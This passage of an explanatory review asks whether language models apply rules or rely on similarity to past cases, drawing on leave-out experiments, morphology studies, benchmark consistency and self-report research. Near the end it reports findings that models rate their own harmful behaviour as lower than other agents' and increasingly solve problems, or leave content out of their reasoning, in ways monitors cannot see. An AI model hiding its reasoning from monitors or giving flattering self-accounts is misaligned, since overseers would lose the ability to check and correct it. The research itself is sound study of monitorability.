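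Hu and colleagues took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, removed the block of 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the rest. Every number still appeared in training. For example, 50 was paired with numbers such as 12 and 88. GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the block but failed in the middle. When they held out a random 30 percent of the sums instead, it got all the held-out sums right, although it had trained on fewer sums. The failure in the middle also appeared when they moved the block, and when they extended the numbers to 499 and enlarged the block in proportion. It disappeared when the block was only ten numbers wide, which left every missing sum close to one in the training data.

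Writing out the steps changed where the model failed. With column addition, GPT-2 could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The second sum needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and removing the block had removed every example of that step. Hu and colleagues see this as more evidence that the model relies on cases. But their definition of rule-based reasoning allows memorized units such as 2 + 7 = 9, as long as the training data can cover them, so a model that lacks one such unit may still have the general procedure. GPT-2 couldn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4, which a child who understands carrying can do.

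The evidence is weaker for larger models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model from 2023, on addition in base 9 and found no obvious drop in accuracy on the block of problems removed from training. The drop appeared when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. Pretraining had apparently helped the model with familiar digits without giving it a procedure that works in any notation.

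Hu and colleagues also removed a much larger block from GPT-3.5's training data, consisting of sums with both numbers between 200 and 500. GPT-3.5 got 97.5 percent of the removed sums right, compared with 99.98 percent when they held out sums at random. They count this gap as a sign of case-based reasoning. The 97.5 percent seems more informative than the gap, because in the middle of the block the nearest training sum differs by 150 in one of the numbers, which makes correct answers there hard to explain by similarity to training sums.

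Another of their experiments complicates the usual account of grokking. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, a task on which earlier researchers had found networks that add angles on a circle. With 80 percent of the pairs in training, chosen at random, the network got everything right. With 92 percent in training but a block of pairs left out, all five networks failed in part of the block. This doesn't show that the earlier networks lacked a rule, because leaving out the block means training a new network, which may learn something different from one that saw pairs from the whole range. A leave-out test therefore shows which examples training needs to produce a general method, but it doesn't directly show how an existing model works.

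Chan and colleagues found that learning in the weights favors rules, while Hu and colleagues found that it favors similarity to past cases. A difference between their tasks may explain the conflicting results. The network can pass the partial-exposure test by ignoring shape, but to add two numbers it has to use both and learn how they combine.

Researchers can also remove examples from a prompt. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten worked examples of base-9 addition, five chosen at random and five that differed from the question in only one digit. Removing the similar examples lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones on all 14 questions they examined. They chose questions on which the examples raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, so the result applies to unfamiliar problems that the model rarely solves without examples.

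### The same procedure in another form

A rule about quantities or steps should work however someone writes the problem down. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested this with planning problems. If chopping takes 10 minutes, boiling takes 30, and mixing takes 5 and has to come last, two cooks working together need 35 minutes. The answer to such problems is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Lin and colleagues wrote the same kind of problem in everyday language, as a graph (a list of steps and the links between them), and as a computer program with its input.

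Models with 1 to 8 billion weights were trained on one of three forms (graphs, code or everyday language) and tested on all three. They did well on the form they had trained on, but training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with everyday language. The models may not have learned the procedure, or they may be able to find the longest chain but not to extract the steps from a recipe.

A second experiment supports the latter explanation, at least in part. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After 40 rounds on graphs followed by 40 on everyday language, it solved 78.2 percent of the everyday problems, the same as GPT-4o without special training. After 80 rounds on everyday language alone, it solved 69.8 percent. The practice on graphs must have taught it something it could use once it had learned to read the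 everyday problems. When the order was reversed, it solved only 43.1 percent.

### Comparing a model with explicit learners

Another approach is to build one learner that uses rules and one that uses stored examples, train both on the language model's training data, and see which better predicts the model's answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, did this for English nouns made from adjectives, such as "availability" and "selfishness". They studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021, because its training text is public.

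In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues describe how the two learners work. The rule learner compares pairs such as "selfish" and "selfishness", extracts what they share, and merges the results into more general rules. Each rule gets a score for how reliably it holds, and the highest-scoring rule that fits a new adjective decides its ending. The exemplar learner stores every pair and adds up how similar the new adjective *x* is to the stored adjectives that take each ending:

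$$S_{\text{-ness}}(x)=\sum_{j\,\text{takes -ness}} n_j\,\text{sim}(x,j)$$

It does the same for "-ity" and picks the ending with the higher total. In one version, each word counts once, so every $n_j$ is 1. In the other, $n_j$ is the number of times the noun appears in the training text. The rule learner also has these two versions.

Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of four suffixes and checked that neither the adjectives nor the two nouns that could be formed from each appeared in GPT-J's training text. They used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two nouns. The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each learner predicted. Guessing would predict 50 percent of them.

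| Suffix (invented example) | Rules, by word | Rules, by frequency | Exemplars, by word | Exemplars, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able (tegornable) | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish (friquish) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive (cormasive) | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous (momogorous) | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

Both learners always choose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish", so the first two suffixes can't separate the accounts. English is less consistent about the other two, as "sensitivity" and "massiveness" show, and the learners make different choices for many words with those suffixes.

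For example, given the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule learner predicts "pepulativity", because its most reliable matching rule adds "-ity" after "-tive". The exemplar learner that counts each word once gives the same answer, since 88 adjectives in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". But "manipulative" is among the closest neighbors, and "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". An exemplar learner that counts by frequency therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

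The frequency-based exemplar learner fits GPT-J best, but not by much. On "-ous" its lead over the better rule learner is 4.6 points, or about 28 of 600 choices. On "-ive" the lead is not statistically significant. The exemplar learner that counts each word once does worse than both rule learners on both suffixes. So the result favors only an exemplar account in which frequency matters a great deal, and even that account fails to predict about 30 percent of GPT-J's choices on these suffixes.

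Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J might use a rule for the consistent suffixes and similarity for the rest, as Pinker and Prince proposed for the past tense. They took real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the training text, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. On a strict version of the two-mechanism account, a speaker builds regular nouns when needed and doesn't store them, so how often a regular noun has appeared shouldn't affect the preference. For all ten suffixes in this test, GPT-J preferred the right noun more strongly when it appeared over 100 times than when it appeared ten times or fewer. Frequency mattered most for suffixes with many nouns of both kinds.

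Hofmann and colleagues show that GPT-J remembers individual nouns, as expected of a model trained to predict how often words appear. This doesn't quite establish their conclusion that GPT-J handles none of the suffixes by rule, because a model could remember "selfishness" and still use a rule to make a noun from "friquish".

GPT-J is old, and there is less evidence about newer models. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-4, from 2023, with 22 native speakers. GPT-4 agreed with the speakers' majority on 44 percent of the "-ive" adjectives and 40 percent of the "-ous" ones, compared with 63 and 50 percent for GPT-J. People's choices best matched the exemplar learner that counts each word once. GPT-4's choices, like GPT-J's, better matched the frequency-based learners, so the larger model still depended on frequent words.

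### Variants of one problem

A model that has a rule should apply it regardless of how the problem is worded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the strongest models of November 2026. Its 544 questions are simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or editing a string of letters. They are grouped into 136 families of four, and the questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout.

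Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model six times and calculated the chance that four tries would all be right. If *c* of the six answers are right, that chance is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

so a single error in six tries lowers it from 1 to 5/15, or one third. To get the score for a family, they multiplied the results for its four questions, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

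A drop of this kind doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a rule. A model that was right 97.8 percent of the time, with errors at random, would get all 16 tries right only 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same single-try accuracy but gets all 16 right much more often, because it tends to get a given question either always right or always wrong.

The pattern of errors within families is more informative. A model that lacked the rule for a family should fail several of its four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8 percent of individual questions correctly on all four tries. It would have passed about 94 percent of families if its failures came in whole families, and 77.4 percent if they were independent. It passed 80.5 percent, which is closer to the second figure. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models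 failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Most failures therefore seem to come from something about a particular question or picture, and visual mistakes account for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model seems to have relied on similarity to past cases. It solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or it accepted a false premise. The best models were close to perfect on tasks that mostly involve following a procedure in text. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on the mathematical and algorithmic families, even when 16 correct answers were required.

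Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to be hard for models, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed it. The scores therefore don't show how reliable models are on ordinary questions. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on one attempt but didn't attempt the variants, so it's unclear whether they would be more consistent than models.

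### Other explanations for right and wrong answers

A model may have seen the test, or something very like it, in training. It is then likely to answer correctly whether it uses a rule or relies on similarity to past cases. Hofmann and colleagues could exclude prior exposure for GPT-J by searching its training text, but not for GPT-4, whose training data isn't public. Kelly and colleagues withhold 432 of their 544 questions from the public to keep them out of training data. Another safeguard is to change the notation, as Hu and colleagues did by using letters in place of digits.

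Tokenization can make two equally new words very different for a model. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Italian. GPT-4o splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which leaves a real diminutive suffix intact. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which offers a clue to a meaning. In a 2024 experiment by Gatti and colleagues, 60 Italian speakers judged which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. Chen and colleagues gave the same task to five language models. The models matched people's choices only 49 to 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. fastText, a simple program that compares overlapping strings of letters, matched them 66 percent of the time. If the language models generalize by similarity, they may be using similarity between tokens, which an experimenter who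 measures similarity by letters or sounds would miss.

Tokenization can't be the only reason models differ from people, however. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested character-level networks on invented Spanish verbs. The networks learned an irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones the way 107 native speakers had.

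A model that has a rule can seem to lack it because it makes mistakes in carrying it out. When Hu and colleagues trained models to recite the rules of addition, the models always selected the right rule but sometimes got a simple operation wrong. For instance, a model asked to remove the last digit from a list of seven might remove two. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Stating the rule in the prompt helps to distinguish mistakes in carrying out a rule from not having the rule. If the model still makes the same errors, they probably come from carrying out the rule.

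### Intervening on a model's internals

Any finite set of answers fits more than one mechanism. Researchers can test what an answer depends on by changing something inside the network while keeping the input the same. If GPT-J forms "pepulativeness" by similarity to "manipulativeness", then weakening its memory of "manipulativeness" should make "pepulativeness" less likely. If it applies a general rule for "-ive", weakening its memory of one word should make little difference, while disrupting the rule should affect every adjective with that suffix. Hofmann and colleagues compared only GPT-J's outputs, so their study can't distinguish between the two.

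Such experiments have succeeded elsewhere. Deleting five frequencies from the modular addition network's scores ruined its answers, and editing the roles of words made GPT-OSS-20b respond as if it had read a different sentence.

Interventions also have limits. Researchers need access to the weights and a good guess about where to look. A network may have several mechanisms for the same task, so disabling one may leave the answer unchanged. Even if an edit works on a thousand inputs, a different mechanism may handle the next one. To check for this, researchers need behavioral tests on cases unlike those they used to find the mechanism.

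### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. A model's own statement of its rule has no fixed place in this ranking because the statement's accuracy must be checked first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to familiar cases | The behavior fits the rule on those cases | Whether the model memorized them |
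| Correct answers to new cases that resemble old ones | The model doesn't need to have stored that exact case | Whether it used a rule or similarity |
| Consistent answers across tries and variants | Success doesn't depend on luck or on one wording | What mechanism produced the answers, and whether a failure was a slip |
| Answers to cases on which the accounts disagree | Which of the accounts predicts the model better | Accounts that nobody compared, such as a narrower rule or similarity that favors one feature |
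| Results of retraining without certain cases | Which cases the training needed | How the original model works |
| Interventions on a model's internals | What the answer depends on | Whether the same mechanism handles other inputs |

Retraining and interventions rank highest because the experimenter changes a possible cause and observes the effect. The other kinds of evidence depend on how well an explanation fits the model's answers. The ranking assumes equally careful experiments, and a well-chosen set of disputed cases can be better evidence than a clumsy intervention.

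Humanity's First Exam provides evidence of consistency in the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The developers of these models keep the weights and training data private, so outside researchers can't alter the models' internals or retrain them with certain cases left out. The best evidence about mechanisms therefore comes from smaller or older models, which may not work the same way.

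## Whether a model can state the rule it uses

Anyone can ask a model what rule it is using, and reliable answers could replace many of the experiments that outside researchers can't run. But a model can use a rule it can't state, and can state a rule it fails to apply. In HERO'S JOURNEY, for example, the strongest model trailed people by more at stating the rule than at using it.

### Grading the rules that models write

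In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models from 2025 solve the 480 grid puzzles of the original ConceptARC collection and write down a rule with each answer. In one version, the models saw each grid as a table of digits that stood for colors, and in the other they saw images. In the main comparison, the models could run Python code.

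The team graded the rules by hand. A correct-intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. When four graders independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85 percent of the time on average.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes their color, and removing the first two. This fits every example, but the color numbers are arbitrary, and the rule produced the wrong grid on the test. OpenAI's o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

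An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude listed the colors that appear least often, sorted them by number and returned the second one. That happened to be the right color, so scoring only the grid would have given Claude full credit.

With text, o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 percent people scored with images. But the stated rule was unintended or incorrect for about 27 percent of o3's right answers, about the same share of Gemini's, 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's. The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule. The rule figures for text combine the team's grades for right and wrong grids.

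| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids were given as text, o3 produced the right grid 20 percentage points more often than Claude but was no better at stating the intended rule. A few of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format. When the grids were given as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so many of their failures came from errors in seeing or drawing the grid rather than from missing the rule.

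The human figure is uncertain because it comes from an earlier study that recorded people's rules only when their grids were right, and 19 percent of those rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Leaving them out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7 to 9 percent. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but nobody knows the exact size of the gap. People also saw only images, so they had no color numbers to mislead them. Nobody has tested whether people who work from tables of digits find the same shortcuts.

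These figures matter only if the models used the rules they wrote. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule that came with it, leaving out rules they couldn't interpret. The grids matched the rules in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the format. The published percentages imply that when tasks were given as text, o3 got the right grid 96 percent of the time if it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 percent if it stated an unintended one.

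A model could still find the grid in some other way and then write a rule to match. A preliminary test on the first set of ARC puzzles makes this less likely for rules about color numbers. The team replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which should not affect a solver who uses the intended rules. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later model, fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. So the model depended on the digits, as many of the rules in the main study suggest, although unfamiliar symbols may also make a grid harder to read.

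The rule a model states describes a single attempt rather than a fixed strategy. When the team ran the three models three times on 48 test grids, overall scores hardly changed, but the stated rule received the same grade in all three runs for only about 55 percent of the grids.

### When stating and using come apart

The ConceptARC models gave the rule and the grid in a single answer, which may help the two agree. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, tested the two abilities separately on older models. They showed a model five input-output pairs from a function such as 20*x* − 13 and asked for the output for a new input. In some runs the model answered directly, and in others it first proposed the function.

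GPT-3.5's success at proposing the right function for a set of examples had almost no correlation with its success at answering correctly from the same examples. GPT-4-turbo usually proposed the right function, but only 30 percent of its answers were correct when it answered directly from the examples, compared with 96 percent when the prompt stated the true function.

The arithmetic suggests why GPT-4-turbo could state more rules than it could use. Suppose the examples include 4 → 67 and 9 → 167. The output rises by 100 while the input rises by 5, so the function multiplies by 20. Since 20 × 4 is 80, it also subtracts 13. For the input 15, the answer is 300 − 13 = 287. A model that answers directly has to do all of this without writing anything down. Writing the function first separates finding the rule from applying it, so the written rule is a step in the calculation as well as a description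 of it.

A rule can help in this way even if it is inaccurate. Liu and colleagues also used a small invented language, in which some words stand for colors and others for repetition. GPT-4-turbo and one of the Llama models translated it better with rules they had proposed than with the true rules, even though some of their own rules were wrong.

### Describing rules learned in fine-tuning

A model that infers a rule from examples in its prompt can look at them again when asked about the rule. A fine-tuned model no longer has the examples, so it has to describe the rule from its weights. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can do this. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between a known city and one labeled only with a code, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement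 identified the coded city. When asked which city it was, the trained models gave the right name, such as Paris, 56 percent of the time.

In another experiment, the training data was mostly single input-output pairs from 19 functions with meaningless names. One function added 14, and another divided by 3 and rounded down. The trained models could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions and work backward from an output to its input. They also managed functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, so they weren't just recognizing common examples. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

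The models seem to have worked out the city or function during training rather than while answering the question. GPT-3.5 did much worse when it had up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning. If it had trouble combining examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to have recalled and combined thousands of them from training while answering.

The models' success depended on what they had to describe. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, the models picked out the right pair more often than chance but still did poorly. In a task with biased coins, they rarely stated a coin's exact bias. But models trained on a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time gave that figure a higher probability than models trained on a 70 percent coin did, so they had learned something about the bias that a single answer didn't reliably show.

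In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues extended the question from facts and functions to a model's own habits. They trained models on examples that showed a behavior but never described it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could then state that the code it writes is insecure.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced three of these experiments on open models. After training on risky bets, a model described itself as risk-seeking in every test answer. After training on insecure code, a model acknowledged this in 85 percent of answers. After training to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, models revealed the word in 56 to 66 percent of answers. Either a very small change to one layer or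 the addition of a single vector to the model's activity was enough to produce these descriptions.

The last result could have a less impressive explanation. For one question, the model had to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that made the model favor anything related to risk would produce the answer "risk" even if the model had no information about its own choices. The vectors were at least topic-specific, since the one for insecure code produced risk-seeking self-descriptions only about 10 percent of the time.

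A model can follow a rule without being able to list what it forbids. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 percent. But when the model was asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the average number of the five it named fell from 0.48 before training to 0.16 after training on example recipes, and to 0.07 after training by reward. Adding 20 training examples that listed the banned ingredients didn't help.

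The model may have learned a different rule from the one Agarwal had in mind. Before training, it mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93 percent of dishes when asked what a professional chef would use. After training, it did so for 36 percent, or 14 percent if it was trained by reward. This fits the rule "don't write these words" better than "don't cook with these ingredients", and a model that avoids writing "garlic" can't easily report that it avoids garlic. When it was asked about particular dishes, the ingredients it said it would use still predicted its recipes with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall.

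### Telling a report from a plausible story

A model's statement about itself is a report if it depends on what the model actually does. If the model would have made the same statement whatever it did, the statement is a plausible story. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carries the 1 when adding was a plausible story. Such a story can still be true by accident. For example, a model's claim that it is polite is probably true, but a person could correctly guess the same about a chatbot they had never used.

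In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways in different situations, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and those of capable AI agents in general. If models have information about their own behavior, their predictions about themselves should be more accurate than their predictions about agents in general.

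The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models saw the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When models saw only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

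The study covered three strong models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They described themselves no more accurately than the smaller models did, although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models learn a theory of how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and apply it to themselves.

Other results suggest that some of a model's statements about itself do reflect its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model broadly harmful, and then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second. If they were only repeating a fixed story about AI assistants, their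 ratings would not have changed with training. Such a rating is a useful warning even if it doesn't draw on any knowledge of the model's own behavior, which is possible because a model that has learned to write like a villain may call itself harmful just because villains do.

*Looking Inward* (2024) provides stronger evidence of self-knowledge. It trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions changed when further training changed their behavior.

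These findings are compatible if a model's success depends on what it has to predict. As Blandfort and Pawar point out, the computation that would produce an answer to one prompt can also supply information about that answer. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't appear in any single computation, so the model can't get the rate this way. The same applies to a general rule, so a model may be able to say how it would inflect one invented verb without having access to the rule that covers all of them. Agarwal's recipe model fits this pattern, since it could answer for a particular dish but couldn't list its bans.

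### Training statements and behavior to agree

Ordinary training rarely rewards a model for describing itself accurately, since it scores each answer separately. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that scores two answers together. In one, the model explains how it behaves, for example how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. In the other, it responds to an actual request of that kind without seeing the explanation. Training rewards the model when the explanation predicts the response. This can change the explanations to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the explanations, or both.

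They first tried the method on coins, where they could calculate the score exactly. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, and told it the true bias of only half of them. If the model says that a coin lands heads with probability *p*, and its own flips of that coin contain *h* heads and *t* tails, then the score is

$$h\log p+t\log(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood of the flips is highest when the stated bias *p* equals the share of heads. With 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −61.1 (using natural logarithms), while 0.5 scores −69.3 and 0.9 scores −76.5. The model can therefore learn to report its own behavior without anyone giving it the right answer.

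Before this training, the model produced reasonable flips of the coins whose bias it hadn't been told, but it couldn't state those biases well. Pres and colleagues applied the method to 40 of these coins and kept the other ten for testing. They measured how well the stated biases matched the model's own flips with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the stated biases are no better than always stating the average. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had been told the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62.

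The second experiment used requests that test a model's safety rules. No formula can decide whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so the model itself acted as a jury whose members followed different ethical theories. A rule that jurors could read differently should score poorly. After the model was trained on the explanations, a separate model that read the rules predicted refusals with 92 percent success, up from 36 percent. Training the behavior instead of the explanations cut failures on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 percent without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

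The training made the model's stated rules much better at predicting its behavior, which is what a user or auditor mostly needs. But accurate predictions, like correct answers in general, don't show that the model applies those rules to produce its behavior.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is better evidence of the rule it used than an explanation it gives afterward, because the answer can depend on that reasoning. This evidence is stronger when the task is harder to do without writing. GPT-4-turbo, for example, could answer only 30 percent of the function questions directly, so when it wrote out a function and then answered correctly, the answer probably depended on the function.

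This evidence is getting weaker. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without any written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes at most.

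A good student needs much less than 40 minutes to work out 20*x* − 13 from five examples, so a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably infer and apply such a rule while writing down something else, or nothing. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it is unclear how often models do it unprompted.

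Written reasoning is still good evidence of the rule a model uses when a task is too long for the model to do without writing out the steps. On shorter tasks, a researcher can test whether a written rule matters by replacing it with another rule that also fits the examples and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match the new rule, the model was using what it had written, and if the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way. The test requires seeing and editing the model's reasoning, which developers of the strongest commercial models often don't let outsiders do.

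## Why inferred rules are often complicated

Models often infer rules that no person would propose. In a grid puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted objects by the code numbers of their colors, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths instead of carrying a one. Such rules can have different causes. The examples may fit too many rules, the rule may be simple only in the model's own terms, the data may contain exceptions, or the subject may have no simple rule at all. The cause matters because a complicated rule doesn't need fixing if it is accurate.

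### Too many rules fit

Suppose a learner has to sort emails into spam and not spam using four yes-or-no features: whether the learner knows the sender, and whether the email has a link, an attachment or the word "urgent". There are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of email. A rule gives each kind one of two labels, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. After the learner sees the labels of 10 kinds, 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit. For any kind it hasn't seen, half of these rules give the label "spam". With a fifth feature, 10 labels would leave about 4.2 million rules.

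The examples alone therefore give the learner no reason to prefer either label for a new kind of email. Its choice depends on its inductive bias, and no bias works for every subject. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites a theorem that for any learning algorithm, there is some source of data from which it will probably learn a bad rule.

Real data often fit no rule perfectly, and then several rules can be about equally good. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies a method meant to recover the principles behind people's choices. A language model reads pairs of chatbot responses, sees which one a person preferred in each pair, and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The method keeps 30 of these principles, and the model uses them to predict choices it hasn't seen.

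PRISM is a collection of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots. A list from DeepSeek v3.1 predicted 65.7 percent of the held-out choices and a list from GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0 percent, but the two lists had little in common. DeepSeek's list favored responses that show understanding of the user's concern or stay in character, while GPT-4o-mini's list favored responses that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow.

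Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often such matches occur. Two equally accurate lists can also make different predictions. Each list was wrong about a third of the time, and if they were wrong on different choices, they could disagree on as many as 68 percent of all choices.

A list of principles isn't a complete rule either, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. Across three datasets and six models, Clifford and colleagues compared the choices a language model made when applying a list with the choices favored by a majority of the principles on that list. The two matched only 73 percent of the time, where coin flips would match 50 percent of the time. Some of the 66 percent accuracy may therefore come from the judging model's own preferences.

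### Simple in whose terms?

The usual measure of a rule's simplicity is its description length, the number of bits it takes to write the rule in a fixed language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that at most $2^k$ rules can have a description of *k* bits or fewer, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Writing out all 16 labels of a spam rule takes 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible rules. In any such language, at most 1,024 of them, or 1 in 64, can have a description of 10 bits or fewer. A learner that picked a rule at random would therefore nearly always get one with no short description.

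A learner can avoid this by choosing the rule that gives the shortest description of the rule and the data together:

$$\text{total length}=L(h)+\sum_i -\log_2 P(y_i\mid x_i,h)$$

Here $L(h)$ is the length of the rule *h*. The sum is the number of bits needed to record the correct labels $y_i$ for the inputs $x_i$, given the probabilities that the rule assigns to them. A rule that predicts every label with certainty adds nothing to the sum. This is the Bayesian weighing of rules, measured in bits instead of probabilities. If each rule's prior is $2^{-L(h)}$, the rule with the shortest total length is also the most probable. A rule such as "powers of two except 32" needs extra bits to state its exception.

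However, the result depends on the language used to express the rule. Suppose 31 principles each vote for response A, for response B or for neither, and the majority wins. This rule takes only a few words to state in English, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which checks one vote at a time and branches on it, needs at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 endpoints to express it exactly. The rule "follow the first principle that applies" needs only 63. A learner that can only express rules as small decision trees will therefore favor a strict order of priority, even if people weigh many considerations together.

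*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* concludes that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. A neural network's language consists roughly of the features it can already compute. Sorting by color code is a short rule for a model that receives the colors as digits, but a person looking at colored squares would need a table of codes to follow it. Adding along parallel paths may also be a short rule for a network that already represents approximate sizes and last digits, though nobody has measured its description length.

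Short rules do come with a guarantee. If a rule of length *L* fits *n* randomly drawn examples perfectly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases}\le\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

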